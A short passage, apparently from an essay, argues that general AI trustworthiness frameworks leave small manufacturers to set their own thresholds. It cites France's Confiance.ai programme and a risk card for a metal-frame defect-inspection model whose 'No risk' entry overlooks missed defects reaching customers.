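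The defenders are right that general frameworks shouldn't set the numbers, but then somebody else has to do that work. In France, it took a large programme. IRT SystemX's *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024) reports that more than 50 partners worked on Confiance.ai for over four years. A firm with one camera and no data scientist can't do the same, and in 2025 Ahangar and colleagues still found no comprehensive framework for manufacturing.

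A company can also fill in the details incorrectly. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, 2023) includes an example of a completed risk card for an industrial inspection system. A model checks photographs of metal frames for defects, and the card provides for manual inspection only of the frames that the model marks as defective. The entry under malfunctions that could affect customers is "No risk", on the grounds that the AI is used only for internal quality control. But a defective frame that the model misses could reach a customer unless a later check catches it. The form covers the right risk, and a reviewer who knew the production line could have corrected the entry by asking where the unmarked frames go next.
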